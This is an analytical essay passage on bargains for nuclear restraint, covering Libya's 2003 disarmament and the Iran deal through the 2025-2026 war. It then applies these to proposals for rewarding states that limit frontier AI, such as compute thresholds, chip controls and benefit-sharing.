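Muammar Gaddafi started Libya's weapons program in 1970 and spent heavily on it for three decades. Pauly reports that late in 2001 or early in 2002 Libya paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges. It also obtained a Chinese warhead design. By then it had only one group of nine centrifuges working, and it had never enriched uranium for a bomb. Some historians think it was buying junk that its scientists couldn't have used. Libyan leaders believed in 2003 that they were a few years from a weapon.

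Libya was under sanctions over both its weapons and the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. By 2003 it was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s. For years the United States had wanted Gaddafi gone, which left nothing to bargain over. From 1998 Washington and London separated the two disputes. UN sanctions would end if Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects, which it did in April 1999, and American sanctions would end if it gave up its weapons programs.

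The United States may also have threatened force. Libya's foreign minister recalled that in 2001 President Bush sent a message through Algeria's president that Libya must get rid of its weapons or he would destroy them. If the minister is right, Coe and Bas were wrong that Washington made no such threat, and Libya is a weaker example of a deal that sanctions alone enforced.

Bush and Vice President Cheney later credited the invasion of Iraq with frightening Gaddafi into disarming. Pauly disputes this. Libya had explored a nuclear deal in earlier talks, and it made its new approach before the invasion. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, Gaddafi almost backed out, and went ahead only after Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister, telephoned to reassure him. This shows that fear alone didn't produce the deal, but the invasion may still have mattered, since everyone could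 see it coming when Libya made its approach.

Reassurance had mattered earlier too. In October 2003 American and British agents seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. They told the Libyans in private and kept the seizure out of the news, and inspectors were in Libya within two weeks. Gaddafi's son later said that handling it quietly had persuaded his father that the Americans and British weren't looking for an excuse to attack.

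Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. By September 2004 everything it had bought from Khan's network had left the country. The United States lifted most of its sanctions, restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism the next month. Britain went further and signed a joint letter with Libya in June 2006 in which each promised not to use force against the other.

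In 2011 Gaddafi's forces tried to put down an uprising, and the United States, Britain and other countries began air strikes that helped the rebels overthrow him. Rebels killed him that October. Pauly considers the intervention a breach of the assurance that had made the 2003 deal possible. That charge is hard for Britain to answer because it had put its promise in writing.

But neither side broke the deal. The exchange of weapons for sanctions relief had been complete for years. The governments that intervened did so to stop a massacre they believed was coming, and they did not claim that Libya had cheated. Officials in Washington hardly considered the earlier bargain when making their decision. In his memoir, Obama mentions only that a few younger staff members worried that countries such as Iran might decide they needed nuclear weapons for protection.

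Keeping his nuclear program might not have saved Gaddafi. His scientists had struggled for 30 years, and a half-built program could have drawn an attack sooner. He gave up some chance of having a bomb by 2011, but nobody can say how large.

### What North Korean and Iranian leaders said about Libya

Whatever its motives, the intervention gave other governments a striking example of a country attacked after it had disarmed. In March 2011, days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country defenceless before an invasion. The same week, Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West, and contrasted this with Iran's refusal to retreat.

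These statements are evidence of how both governments justified their programs, and weaker evidence of their actual motives. North Korea had already tested two bombs by then, so it can't have built its first one because of what happened to Libya. The example may still have made it less willing to disarm. When John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, a senior North Korean diplomat called the comparison absurd because Libya had only been at an early stage. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, four years after Khamenei's remarks, but unlike Libya it kept thousands of its centrifuges.

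## What does the Iranian case show, from 2015 to 2026?

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its uranium enrichment. The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, allowed some enrichment to continue, so Iran kept thousands of centrifuges. Iran stayed within the main limits for more than three years, including a full year after the United States left the deal. By December 2026 the United States and Iran were at war, and no inspector could say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

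### What each side gave in 2015

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Many power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and bombs use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The early stages of enrichment take the most effort. Reaching 3.67 percent takes more than half the work needed to reach 90 percent, and reaching 60 percent takes more than nine-tenths of it.

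Iran accepted these main limits:

- For 15 years it would not enrich above 3.67 percent.
- For 15 years it would keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, down from about 10,000 kg. That amount, weighed as the gas that centrifuges process, holds about 7 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg as enough for a bomb.
- For ten years it would enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. It had installed about 19,000 in all.
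- It would stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, for 15 years, and rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it made little plutonium.

American officials estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time needed to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Building the bomb itself would have taken more time.

In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had made the cuts, the other parties lifted their main nuclear sanctions. Iran could sell oil freely again and regained access to its frozen reserves abroad. The US Treasury estimated that about $50 billion of those reserves was usable. The United States kept its own ban on most trade with Iran. To suspend the sanctions that Congress had written into law, the president signed waivers that he had to renew every few months.

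Either side could respond to a breach. Any party could bring back UN sanctions through a procedure called snapback, which no veto could block. Iran stated in the text that it would treat new nuclear sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments.

### The paying state left first

The IAEA reported on Iran's compliance every few months. Iran twice went slightly over its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and shipped the excess abroad. Inspectors otherwise found it within the main limits, and the Trump administration certified Iran's compliance to Congress twice in 2017.

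President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its limits would expire and that it didn't cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported. He reimposed the sanctions and said that Iran would eventually want a new deal.

In Spaniel's model, the builder's ability to restart its weapons program should deter the other state from withdrawing its concessions, unless threats alone can restrain the builder. Trump evidently expected pressure to work.

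Iran waited a year while European governments tried and failed to replace the lost trade. From May 2019 it dropped the limits one at a time, announcing each step in advance. It passed the 300 kg and 3.67 percent limits that July and reached 20 percent enrichment in January 2021. It began enriching to 60 percent that April, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant, which it blamed on Israel. The table combines IAEA figures with American officials' estimates of how quickly Iran could make the material for one bomb.

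| Date | Highest enrichment | Stockpile | Time to make material for one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 20% | About 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium | 2 to 3 months |
| January 2016 to mid-2019 | 3.67% | Up to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | About a year |
| February 2023 | 60% | 88 kg at 60% | About 12 days |
| June 2025 | 60% | 441 kg at 60% | Probably under a week |
| December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

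Iran didn't build a bomb in these years, and American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that it wasn't building one. This only partly fits the simple model, in which a builder arms once it loses its payments. Iran may have feared an attack if it went further, or it may have been improving its position for the next negotiation, and either motive would have produced the same behaviour.

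### From air strikes to war

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its non-proliferation obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before a planned round of US-Iranian talks. American aircraft then bombed Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026). By the agency's yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, but nobody outside Iran knows how much of it survived.

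Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback that August, and UN sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid.

The United States and Iran negotiated again in February 2026. American officials later said they had offered to supply reactor fuel if Iran stopped enriching uranium. Iran insisted on its right to enrich. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said on 27 February that Iran had agreed not to accumulate enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked the next day, so nobody learned whether Iran would have kept that promise.

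Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. According to National Herald's *Iran's navy chief signals action against US naval blockade*, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, on 2 March, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran on 13 April. The two countries had agreed to a ceasefire a few days earlier.

### The June memorandum

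Iran then demanded the immediate release of $12 billion from about $100 billion in frozen assets, but Washington refused to release money in advance, according to Ynet's *Trump faces political risk as Iran insists on immediate cash release* (2026). Trump also risked having his deal compared with the Obama-era deals he had attacked. Mohsen Rezaei, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, named a larger sum, $24 billion, and called it "a test of trust", according to CNA's *Iran says frozen funds key to progress in US talks* (2026).

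Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June. It envisaged that Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, with a permanent end to sanctions left for the next stage. Iranian media described a draft that included 60 days of talks on nuclear issues and on lifting all American sanctions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Media Says US Draft Deal Includes 60-Day Nuclear Talks* (2026).

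The two sides didn't agree in public on the first payment. Iran announced that the United States would release $12 billion. American officials didn't confirm this, and suggested that Iran would have to spend the money on American goods, according to The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026).

Fighting resumed in July. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said it began just 15 days after the June agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. By late August the Trump administration had reportedly rejected a return to the June framework, and the White House confirmed that no talks were under way, according to i24NEWS's *Trump administration rejects return to preliminary Iran deal framework* (2026). In September Iran offered to end the fighting and open the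 strait in seven days, according to ABC News' *Where things stand after Iran's new pitch for a deal* (2026), but Trump rejected the offer.

### What the November reports establish

On 9 November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, citing unnamed sources, reported that the United States had accepted a Pakistani-Qatari proposal. Under the terms described in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026), Iran would enrich uranium to 3.67 percent on its own soil, dilute its 60 percent uranium and readmit inspectors. It would receive $6 billion to $9 billion of its frozen money once a deal was reached, the United States would end the blockade, and the strait would reopen.

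The Iranian news site Tabnak's *قطر خبر توافق ایران و آمریکا را تکذیب کرد* reports that a senior Qatari official told Al Jazeera the same day that the published details on enrichment and frozen assets were "completely false", though talks on ending the war continued. Reuters had confirmed much less. In its dispatch, carried by Al-Monitor as *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026), a senior Iranian official said on 5 November that Iran had sent a nuclear proposal but would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands, including an end to sanctions, the release of frozen assets and war reparations. The official did not give an enrichment level or say what Iran wanted in return for the nuclear proposal. So the reported terms may describe a mediator's idea, but they aren't evidence of what either government would accept.

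Later in November the dispute centred on Iran's uranium stockpile. Hindustan Times, again relying on Al Arabiya's unnamed source, reported that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and not enrich uranium again. Araghchi ruled out sending the material abroad. Iranian officials had earlier suggested diluting it under IAEA supervision.

As of 4 December there was no nuclear agreement. On 1 December Trump said the United States was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form" (The Korea Times, *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran*, 2026). Qatar said the same day that it was still in contact with all parties (IBTimes UK, *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*). On 4 December the blockade was still in force, and Iran's president was due to meet the prime minister of Pakistan, another mediator (Asharq Al-Awsat, *إيران تُجهّز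 قوات تحسباً لإنزال جوي أميركي*).

### Did the price rise as the program advanced?

Before the 2025 strikes, the main change was that the same concessions would have secured less restraint from Iran. In 2022 negotiators came close to restoring the 2015 deal, with much the same sanctions relief. But American officials expected breakout time to be well under a year even under the old limits, because Iran had learned to build and run faster centrifuges. Iran also wanted a guarantee that no later American president would withdraw, which President Biden could not give. Both changes fit Bas and Coe's claim that later deals require larger concessions.

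Iran's demands in 2026 are harder to interpret. Iran is asking for more than it received in 2015, but it wants reparations and an end to the blockade in exchange for ending a war and reopening the Strait of Hormuz. Its seven conditions don't show how much it wants for that and how much it wants for limiting its nuclear program.

American offers, by contrast, seem to have shrunk. According to Weiss, Trump told PBS News in May that he would not give sanctions relief in return for Iran's highly enriched uranium. Even the disputed figure of $6 billion to $9 billion is far below the $50 billion or so that Iran could use after 2015. A state that can credibly threaten war has less need to offer concessions, and Trump may have believed that the United States could now make such a threat after Israel badly damaged Iran's air defences in 2024.

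But Gulf producers exported only about 80 percent as much oil in November as before the war, according to IBTimes UK, and American warships had to escort most of what passed through the strait. The blockade has hurt Iran too, where consumer prices in October were 88.7 percent higher than a year earlier. Each government can therefore believe that the other will soon have to settle for less.

### Do waivers show that Washington can't commit?

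The United States relied on waivers in both 2015 and 2026. That alone doesn't show bad faith, because a waiver that lapses when inspectors find cheating gives Iran a reason to comply.

In 2018, the United States ended sanctions relief after a change of president, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. If relief can end regardless of what the builder does, it is worth less from the start. Suppose relief worth 10 a year would be worth 100 today if it lasted forever. A 10 percent chance each year that a new government cancels it lowers that value to about 53. Foreign firms also take this risk into account. An oil company won't plan a 20-year project around a waiver that may lapse within months, so Iran loses part of the benefit even while the waiver lasts.

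This may help explain why Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad in 2015 but refuses to do so now. If Washington broke its promise, Iran could not recover uranium it had sent to Russia or the United States, but it could re-enrich uranium it had diluted and kept at home, given time and working centrifuges. Because Iran could reverse dilution, it gives Washington less than removal would.

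The dispute over the order of talks has the same cause. According to Al-Monitor, Washington insists that initial negotiations include nuclear issues, while Iran wants its seven demands met first. Each side would lose much of its leverage by going first, Iran by giving up the uranium and opening the strait, and Washington by lifting the blockade and the sanctions.

### What force did to the value of a deal

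Bombing wrecked much of Iran's known enrichment capacity, so Washington had less to seek in exchange for concessions. It also left inspectors unable to monitor the rest. The IAEA doesn't know the exact location of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). In September 2026, the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A deal would now be more useful to Washington as a source of information, even if there are fewer plants to limit.

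Sanctions and the blockade have made relief more valuable to Iran, but the fighting has made American promises harder to believe. The June 2025 attack came just before a planned round of talks, and the February 2026 attack came two days after one. Araghchi asks what an agreement would be worth if war resumed two months later. This resembles Pauly's assurance dilemma, but Iran had not met the American demands when the attacks came, so the attacks don't show that the United States would punish compliance.

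Iran applies the same reasoning to inspectors. Its mission in Vienna said in November that attackers could use what inspectors learn, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says inspectors can't demand access to the bombed plants until the IAEA condemns the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) replies that openness is the best protection against attack, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't let a member make inspections conditional on a political statement by the agency. The editorial has the better legal argument. Its claim about protection is weaker, because the IAEA was still inspecting Natanz and Fordow when Israel attacked in June 2025.

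Both sides may also have reason to wait. Congress will probably refuse more money for the war in the new year, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. If Iran expects the American threat to weaken, it has less reason to accept poor terms now. Washington also has reason to wait if it expects the blockade to weaken Iran first.

### Did the 2015 deal work, or did it pay for delay?

Defenders of the 2015 deal say it worked until the United States abandoned it. Iran kept to the main limits while it received sanctions relief, and began accumulating uranium enriched to 60 percent only after that relief ended. Some of the deal's opponents later agreed in part. Moshe Ya'alon, who had opposed the deal as Israel's defence minister, said in 2021 that the American withdrawal was the main mistake of the previous decade's Iran policy.

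Critics say the deal paid Iran to wait, because Iran would have been free to expand its nuclear program once the limits expired, with a richer economy and better centrifuges. President Obama conceded in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero from about the thirteenth year of the deal. Critics also say that Iran could spend the money from sanctions relief on missiles and armed groups, and that it had kept its old records of weapons research, which Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

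The inspectors' reports support the deal's defenders on compliance, but they don't show what Iran would have done after the limits expired. The critics' best point is that the other parties promised lasting relief in return for limits with end dates, whereas in Spaniel's model restraint lasts as long as the concessions do. Had the deal survived, Iran could have begun adding centrifuges in 2026, and the power to bring back UN sanctions would already have lapsed in October 2025. The other parties would have needed a second deal, and they would have had less to threaten Iran with.

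They would also have had more time to negotiate it, because the limits of 3.67 percent and 300 kg would have stayed in force until January 2031, with inspectors checking them. After the withdrawal, Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to probably less than a week by 2025. Supporters of pressure answer that President Biden enforced the oil sanctions too loosely, and that the bombing destroyed plants that the deal would have left standing. But the bombing also left the IAEA unable to account for the 440.9 kg, which Iran could not have produced without breaking the 2015 limits.

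## What could a leading AI state offer a rival for giving up its own frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Several researchers have proposed that a state leading in frontier AI should reward other states for accepting limits on their own AI. Many of these proposals borrow openly from nuclear diplomacy. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) echoes Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology.

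A leader might want such a deal because a rival could use advanced AI for cyberattacks or weapons design, or because a close race could tempt both sides to cut back on safety testing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) argues that a state might gain more from a reliable share of the benefits of the leader's AI than from joining a risky race.

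### Who would pay whom

The closest parallel to a nuclear bargain would be a leading AI state offering concessions to a close rival, such as the United States offering them to China. Dennis and colleagues, who discuss this only briefly, suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer competitors limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be politically harder and riskier than sharing benefits with other countries.

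In most proposals, the leader offers benefits to smaller states. Few of these states could train a frontier model, so the leader would mainly get other things in return, such as safety rules or help keeping advanced chips from a competitor. In O'Keefe's plan, a coalition of states would regulate AI at home and keep high-risk models from non-members. Shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation.

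Some American allies could bargain for more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) lists what they could pool without the United States: Dutch chipmaking machines, East Asian chip plants, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. This gives them something like nuclear latency. Belfield doubts they would use it, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection, but thinks the possibility gives them some leverage.

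The United States and China could also jointly offer concessions to third states, much as the United States and the Soviet Union jointly enforced the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Coe and Vaynman's account. Belfield sees appeal in an international AI agency that includes China, since no major developer could then undercut the others on safety. But the two countries' rivalry, Chinese anger over American chip export controls, and American fear of espionage make an agency of American allies more likely.

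### What the recipient would give up

The simplest form of restraint is a limit on training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has usually produced more capable models, and large clusters of chips are easier to detect than software.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals whose lowest thresholds range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train GPT-2 in 2019 and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train GPT-4 in 2022, so GPT-4 would have crossed even the highest of these thresholds. Crossing a threshold usually triggers oversight rather than a ban, but a state that agreed to stay below one would be giving up the kind of model its rivals built years ago.

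A fixed limit also restrains a rival less over time, because developers learn to do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a state limited to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could build what had once taken 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The proposals therefore include regular reviews, and the state offering concessions would have to renegotiate the limit at each one.

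States could also restrain themselves by moving their most advanced work into a joint project. Under a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, only a joint laboratory could train models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and even that laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose reserving training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a multinational consortium. A state that joined would stop building frontier AI alone but would still help build it.

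A state could also agree to a delay. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that requires audits above a compute threshold and lets a network of government AI safety institutes pause development when the risks are unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extinction risk from AI, favours an internationally coordinated halt in its 2025 research agenda. A halt would bind the leader too, so its own restraint would be a large part of what it offered.

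### Payment for restraint and sharing for fairness

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives for sharing the benefits of AI: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country's ability to develop and regulate technology on its own terms), and geopolitical aims. Offering benefits in exchange for restraint falls under geopolitical aims, but many sharing proposals have nothing to do with restraint.

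A payment for restraint has to stop if the recipient starts training a frontier model, or it buys nothing, but that would be no reason to stop funding medical AI in poor countries. Aid based on fairness should go to the countries with the greatest need, while a state buying restraint has most reason to pay those best able to build frontier AI. Aid meant to support self-determination can even work against restraint, because it involves giving countries the chips and training to develop their own AI.

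In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) distinguish resources that spread through markets from those that someone shares deliberately. The distinction matters because no state will limit its AI development in return for something it can buy anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's freely available Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times. A leading state can create something to offer by restricting trade and then relaxing the restrictions for states that cooperate, though Dennis and colleagues warn that this could become a way to coerce weaker countries.

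### What the leader could take back

The proposals contain seven main kinds of offer. They differ in how much control the leader keeps after delivery.

| Offer | How the leader would deliver it | Could the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models through a service | Online access to models on the leader's computers | Yes, at any time |
| Model weights | A copy for a government or licensed company | No |
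| Chips | Licensed exports | It could stop new shipments, but could disable delivered chips only through built-in controls |
| Computing capacity | Remote use of the leader's data centres | Yes, at any time |
| A share of revenue | Yearly transfers, a fund or company shares | It could stop future transfers more easily than it could recover shares |
| Votes in a joint developer | A founding agreement | Not legally, but it could ignore the votes if it held the computers |
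| A promise not to attack or coerce | A declaration or treaty, perhaps with inspections | Yes, by breaking it |

### Access to models through a service

A leading state could let another state use its best models online without handing them over. The developer keeps the models on its own computers, so it can block dangerous requests, limit changes to the models and see how customers use them. In Belfield's plan for a joint project, users in all member countries could get this kind of access.

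For some rivals, ordinary access to the leader's models would already be a concession. According to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their leading models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in January 2025. But a state with strong models of its own would gain only to the extent that the leader's were better. The leader might also withhold the abilities most relevant to national security, which would make the offer safer but less valuable.

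The main objection is that the recipient becomes dependent. A country might build its hospitals, tax offices and factories around a foreign model, and the leader could then threaten to switch it off. Dennis and colleagues think a country that had planned around such access could end up more vulnerable than if it had never had it. They say benefit-sharing will probably need mechanisms to hold the leader to its commitments, but they don't settle how to design them.

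In Spaniel's model, the recipient has a reason to comply because the leader can stop the concession. That power also makes the concession frightening to a rival, especially one that has let its own AI industry shrink.

### Weights and chips

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without the developer's help. Giving a rival the weights would therefore remove most of its dependence on the leader, but it would also give the rival the capability that the deal was meant to keep it from acquiring.

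Belfield likens transferring model weights to supplying power stations with low-enriched uranium from a central enrichment plant. The joint project would train the model and send it to licensed companies or public agencies in member countries. These recipients could adapt it and offer it to local users, while inspectors checked that nobody copied it or trained it for dangerous tasks.

Reactor fuel is an imperfect comparison for model weights. A power station uses up its fuel, and inspectors can measure how much is left, whereas a thief can copy weights without removing anything, and the supplier cannot recall the copy. Low-enriched uranium also needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, while a frontier model is already the finished product. Belfield relies on strict security and would send weights only to members of the project, which excludes China, so the plan may be a reasonable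 way to reward allies but offers a rival nothing.

Chips would give the recipient less of what it needs, because it must also have engineers, data and electricity. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. Belfield cites an estimate that these chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the agreement would affect very little of the chip trade.

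The chip supply would also work as a continuing incentive. AI chips go out of date within a few years, or even months, so a country can't stockpile enough of them to stay at the frontier. It has to keep buying, and the suppliers can stop selling if it breaks the rules. This is close to the fuel oil arrangement in the Agreed Framework, except that chips, unlike burnt oil, keep working for years after delivery.

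Robert Trager and colleagues had earlier proposed certification in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, while Belfield's agency would monitor individual companies and data centres. Certified states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could deny those jurisdictions specialised chips. The reward for certification is access to markets as well as hardware, which would matter most to countries that export a lot.

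Neither plan requires a certified state to give up frontier AI. A country that met the safety rules could import the chips and train larger models than before. Both plans would therefore secure supervision of frontier AI more than abstention from it. That might be acceptable to someone who worries mainly about accidents, but not to someone who worries about a rival's power.

The strongest objection to sharing either weights or chips is that it could make a race more likely. Dennis and colleagues cite a model of AI competition by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, in which sharing technology may bring a lagging state close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. The example below, which is not from their work, shows how this can happen.

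Suppose the winner of an AI race gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. A rival with a 30 percent chance of winning, which would have to spend 10 to compete, can expect a net gain of 20 from racing. A guaranteed benefit worth 25 would persuade it to stay out. But if that benefit is technology that raises its chance of winning to 45 percent, racing is worth 35, and 25 is no longer enough. Fuhrmann's finding about civilian nuclear aid raises a similar worry.

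Dennis and colleagues and Belfield both reply that suppliers could restrict what recipients do with the hardware:

- **Remote computing.** The leader could keep the chips and rent out their use. The cloud provider could check that customers weren't training high-risk models, and could cut them off if they were.
- **Limited connections.** Manufacturers could restrict how fast chips exchange data, so that a buyer could run finished models but couldn't combine thousands of chips to train a new one.
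- **Expiring permission.** A chip could require a regular coded signal from the supplier and slow down or stop without it.

Remote computing is the most practical of these because companies already sell it. Dennis and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how feasible the controls inside chips are or what drawbacks they would have. A rival might also refuse to fill its data centres with chips that a foreign government could turn off.

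All of this assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous clusters of scarce chips. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to train models across many smaller sites. The leader would then have less to offer or withhold.

### A share of the money

A leading state could offer a rival money without handing over any AI technology, and the rival could spend it on whatever it values most. Dennis and colleagues describe several ways to share money. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal by O'Keefe and others, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's output. Governments could also tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends.

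These plans mostly aim at fairness, but a leader could make the same payments conditional, so that a rival receiving a yearly share of AI revenue would lose it by returning to the race. Dividends have the further advantage of rising as the leader's companies succeed, which is when the rival would most regret having stayed out.

Whether anyone would pay is doubtful. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Companies also have duties to their shareholders, and when Dennis and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was reportedly planning to leave a structure that capped investors' returns and sent the rest to a nonprofit. The proposal would have companies make the promise early, before the profits exist and while it costs little. Dennis and colleagues add that companies are more likely to keep the promise if it is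 legally binding.

Even a generous offer can fail if the rival doubts it will be paid. In the example, racing is worth 20 to the rival, but a promised 25 is worth only 17.5 if the rival sees a 70 percent chance of receiving it. The leader would have to promise about 29 to match the value of racing. The rival could also spend the money on chips and researchers, which is a milder form of Chadefaux's problem that concessions can give the recipient more power.

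A large rival may care more about its security than about money. China's leaders would presumably worry about what the leading state could do to them with much better AI, and a payment wouldn't address that concern.

### Votes in a joint developer

A seat in the organisation that builds frontier AI would give a state some control over how others use the technology. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. The allies would supply chips, researchers and energy, and share the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

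Belfield considers giving each member one vote, or giving more votes to members that pay more, as the International Monetary Fund does. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as another model. Intelsat tied members' votes to their investment, so the United States had the largest say but still had to deal with partners.

Belfield doubts that Washington would risk deadlock or being outvoted, and expects it to make the final decisions after consulting the others. That would make the F-35 fighter program the closest model. Allies that paid more into that program got more technology and earlier access, but the United States stayed in charge. The allies' power would come mainly from their ability to leave and take their resources with them.

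That power would shrink once the project had what it needed. During the Second World War, Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project, but the United States left them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Belfield contrasts this with the proposed partnership, in which allies and companies would settle terms before they invested. But the data centres would be in the United States, under American security, so an ally that had been cheated could withhold future help but could not take back the finished models.

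Belfield would not give China a seat in the partnership, because the risk of espionage and theft would be too high. The partnership would also keep the most advanced chips from China. So it could persuade Britain or Japan not to build frontier AI separately, but its approach to China, the most capable rival, is mainly to deny it access.

### A promise not to use the advantage

A rival probably wants safety from the leader's AI more than anything else. Belfield argues that a state that expects to lose the race can accept the leader's dominance, negotiate, or threaten to retaliate with anything from sanctions to military strikes. The leader could therefore offer a negative security guarantee, a promise not to use its AI to attack the rival, coerce it or undermine its government.

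Such a promise is easy to make and gives the rival nothing tangible, so the rival may not believe it. Russia made a similar promise to Ukraine in 1994. Belfield thinks an allied project could support the promise with evidence. It could tell the rival when a large training run would begin and how much compute it would use, share edited safety test results, and perhaps allow inspections like those in nuclear arms treaties. A surprise attack would also be harder to prepare in secret if allies and companies had to agree to it.

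That last argument depends on the allies having real influence. If Washington makes the decisions and only consults them, they can complain but can't veto an attack. The coalition would also be promising that its intentions were peaceful while still blocking the rival's chip imports.

The leader could back its words by sharing defensive technology. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI that protects computer networks, and point out that the United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. Collision warnings are safe to share because they are of little use to an attacker. Cyber defence is riskier to share because a model that finds software weaknesses for engineers to repair can also find them for an intruder.

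## Has access to foreign chips and models led any state to stop building its own?

No government is publicly known to have offered another state chips or models in return for giving up frontier AI. Governments have granted access for other reasons, such as trade, revenue and keeping customers away from Chinese suppliers. These cases can show whether access replaces a state's own effort, but not whether a state would accept a deal that required it to stop.

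Foreign chips can replace domestic chips, but a state can also use them to train its own models. Finished foreign models are more likely than foreign chips to make domestic models unnecessary.

### What the US-China dialogue produced

In late September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, but none of its stated aims limits what either country may build. The two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

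Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even if both sides keep to it, the agreement restricts how armies use AI but not which models laboratories can train.

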